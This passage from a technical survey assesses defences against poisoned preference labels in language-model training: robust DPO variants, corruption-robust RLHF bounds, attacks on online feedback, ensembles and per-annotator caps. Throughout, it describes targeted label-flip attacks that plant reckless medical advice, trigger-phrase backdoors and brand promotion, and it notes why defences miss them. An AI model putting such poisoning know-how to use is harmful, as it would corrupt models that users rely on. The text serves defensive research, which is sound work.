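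Detection was much better in simulations with a simple linear model where the researchers flipped labels only on very one-sided questions. RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flipped labels and 0.8% of the honest ones. A version of the outlier approach flagged 99% of the flipped labels but also 35% of the honest ones.

Another simulation comes closer to targeted contamination because it tied the label flips to a feature unrelated to people's real preferences. Luo and colleagues measured the angle between the learned preference and the true one, where zero means that the model weighs the features correctly relative to one another. Ordinary DPO was off by about 34 degrees and RW-DPO, the best of the robust methods, by 32, compared with 9 degrees for training on the correct labels.

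### What the theory guarantees

Mathematical guarantees usually limit how much worse a model can get as contamination increases. Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error in the learned scores is at most a constant times $(s + k)/n$, where $s$ is the number of corrupted labels, $k$ the number of scores to learn and $n$ the number of comparisons. The error itself therefore grows no faster than the square root of the corrupted share. With more data, the error is guaranteed to vanish only if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the dataset. Luo and colleagues object that in real collections the share of wrong labels doesn't shrink as the data grow.

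*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) allows a stronger attacker, who sees the finished dataset and can alter up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of it in any way, including by changing the responses. The method fits a reward model while leaving out the fraction $\varepsilon$ of comparisons that fit it worst, and repeats the selection and fitting until the fit stops improving. It then looks for the policy that does best under pessimistic assumptions about what remains uncertain.

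The guarantee depends on coverage, meaning how well the dataset represents every kind of response:

- With full coverage, the loss in performance grows roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon$, so a hundredfold cut in contamination cuts the maximum loss about a hundredfold.
- With weaker coverage, the loss may grow with the square root of $\varepsilon$, and the same cut reduces the maximum loss tenfold.
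- With a different weak condition, it may grow with the fourth root of $\varepsilon$, and the same cut reduces it only about threefold.

These guarantees concern average performance under a linear model, and the developer must know $\varepsilon$. They don't rule out the medicine attack. The bound for full coverage is also inversely proportional to a measure of how well the data cover the rarest kind of response, so it allows a much larger loss when a topic makes up only 1% of the comparisons. The problem is worse for a trigger phrase, because honest comparisons don't cover it at all.

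### Attacks on feedback collected during training

In online training, the developer collects feedback while the model learns, and can ask for more where the answers look uncertain. *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who intercepts and changes this feedback. The training method under attack compares each new behaviour with a fixed reference many times and turns the average result into a reward. The attacker can force the method to learn a chosen behaviour by making every other behaviour look worthless.

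Their defence assumes that the attacker can change at most $C$ of the $m$ results for each behaviour. No defence can work without such a limit. The method raises the average result $\bar{o}$ to $\bar{o} + \frac{C}{C+m}(1-\bar{o})$, so it still explores behaviours that the attacker has marked down. If the attacker can change 10 results in 100, an average of 0.20 rises to 0.27. Yang and colleagues prove that the method learns a nearly optimal policy. The number of comparisons needed does not increase when $C$ is small, but grows in proportion to $C$ when it is large.

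The defence was tested in an 11 by 11 grid, where the best policy moves right and the attacker wants the program to move down. Under attack, the defended program made the best move 97.72% of the time, the same as an undefended program with no attacker. The settings in the paper imply about 8 trillion comparisons for each behaviour, of which the attacker could change about 5 million, or one in 1.6 million. An attack that small would barely change an average. For larger attacks, the guarantee in this grid would require the same ratio of total to changed comparisons, and nobody could collect that much human feedback.

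### Several reward models and limits on each contributor

An ensemble is a group of reward models that each score a response, and the developer uses the average, median or lowest score. Shi and colleagues list ensemble-based filtering among existing ways to clean preference data. Bukharin and colleagues mention ensembles as a remedy for over-optimisation, in which a language model finds responses that score well without being good. No published study appears to have tested an ensemble against targeted label flips.

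How a developer divides the data would probably matter more than the number of models. Suppose five reward models each train on a random fifth of the dataset in the medicine example. Each gets about 200 comparisons on the topic, with about 80 cautious labels left, so all five almost certainly learn to prefer the reckless answer. If the developer divides the data by annotator instead, one malicious annotator can affect only one model, and taking the median of the five scores limits that model's influence. Either way, the developer has to train and run five models, each with a fifth of the data.

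A simpler precaution is to limit how much data each contributor can add. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT's prompts, which it capped at 200 per customer. If a developer counted at most 50 comparisons per annotator on each topic, an attacker trying to outweigh 600 honest labels would need at least 13 accounts instead of one. The cap does little if attackers can easily open new accounts, and developers can't apply it to a downloaded dataset that doesn't identify the annotators.

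Caps also discard honest work. In HH-RLHF, about 20 workers supplied 80% of the data. Limiting each worker to 1% of the original total would remove about 96,000 of the 160,000 comparisons. A developer could instead estimate a reliability weight for each annotator, as the older method Crowd-BT does. But an annotator with unusual opinions would presumably get a low weight, just as they would get a low agreement score.

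### What each method costs and what researchers tested it against

Robust training usually adds little computation, but it can reduce accuracy when the labels are clean. In simulations without flipped labels, Luo and colleagues measured an error of 0.162 for ordinary DPO, 0.178 for RW-DPO and 0.445 for the corrected loss, which adjusted for label errors that weren't there.

| Method | Extra cost | Contamination in the tests |
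|---|---|---|
| Corrected loss | Almost no computation, but more comparisons | Random flips |
| Outlier approach | Negligible computation | Random flips, plus simulated human errors for robots |
| RW-DPO | One formula per comparison after an ordinary DPO run | Random flips, plus feature-dependent flips in simulations |
| Defence for online training | Many more comparisons if the attacker can change many | A deliberate attack in a grid world |
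| Ensemble divided by annotator | Several reward models | No published test |
| Contributor caps | Lost honest labels | No published test |

Some recent work claims to cover deliberate attacks. *TPO* (2026) describes its test as a poisoning attack. In the test, 10–40% of the labels in a small benchmark on emotions were swapped, either at random or by margin. These rates are far higher than the 0.3% used in a successful attack on one language-model dataset, and the swaps were not meant to promote a particular answer. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) notes that earlier robust methods for fixed datasets dealt with random noise or changes in the kind of data. It proposes versions of DPO designed to withstand an attacker who can flip a limited number of labels.

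Even a perfect method of this kind would miss a good answer that praises a brand, because its label is already correct. It might also give full weight to comparisons that contain a trigger, if it reduces the weight of only those labels that disagree with the model's predictions.
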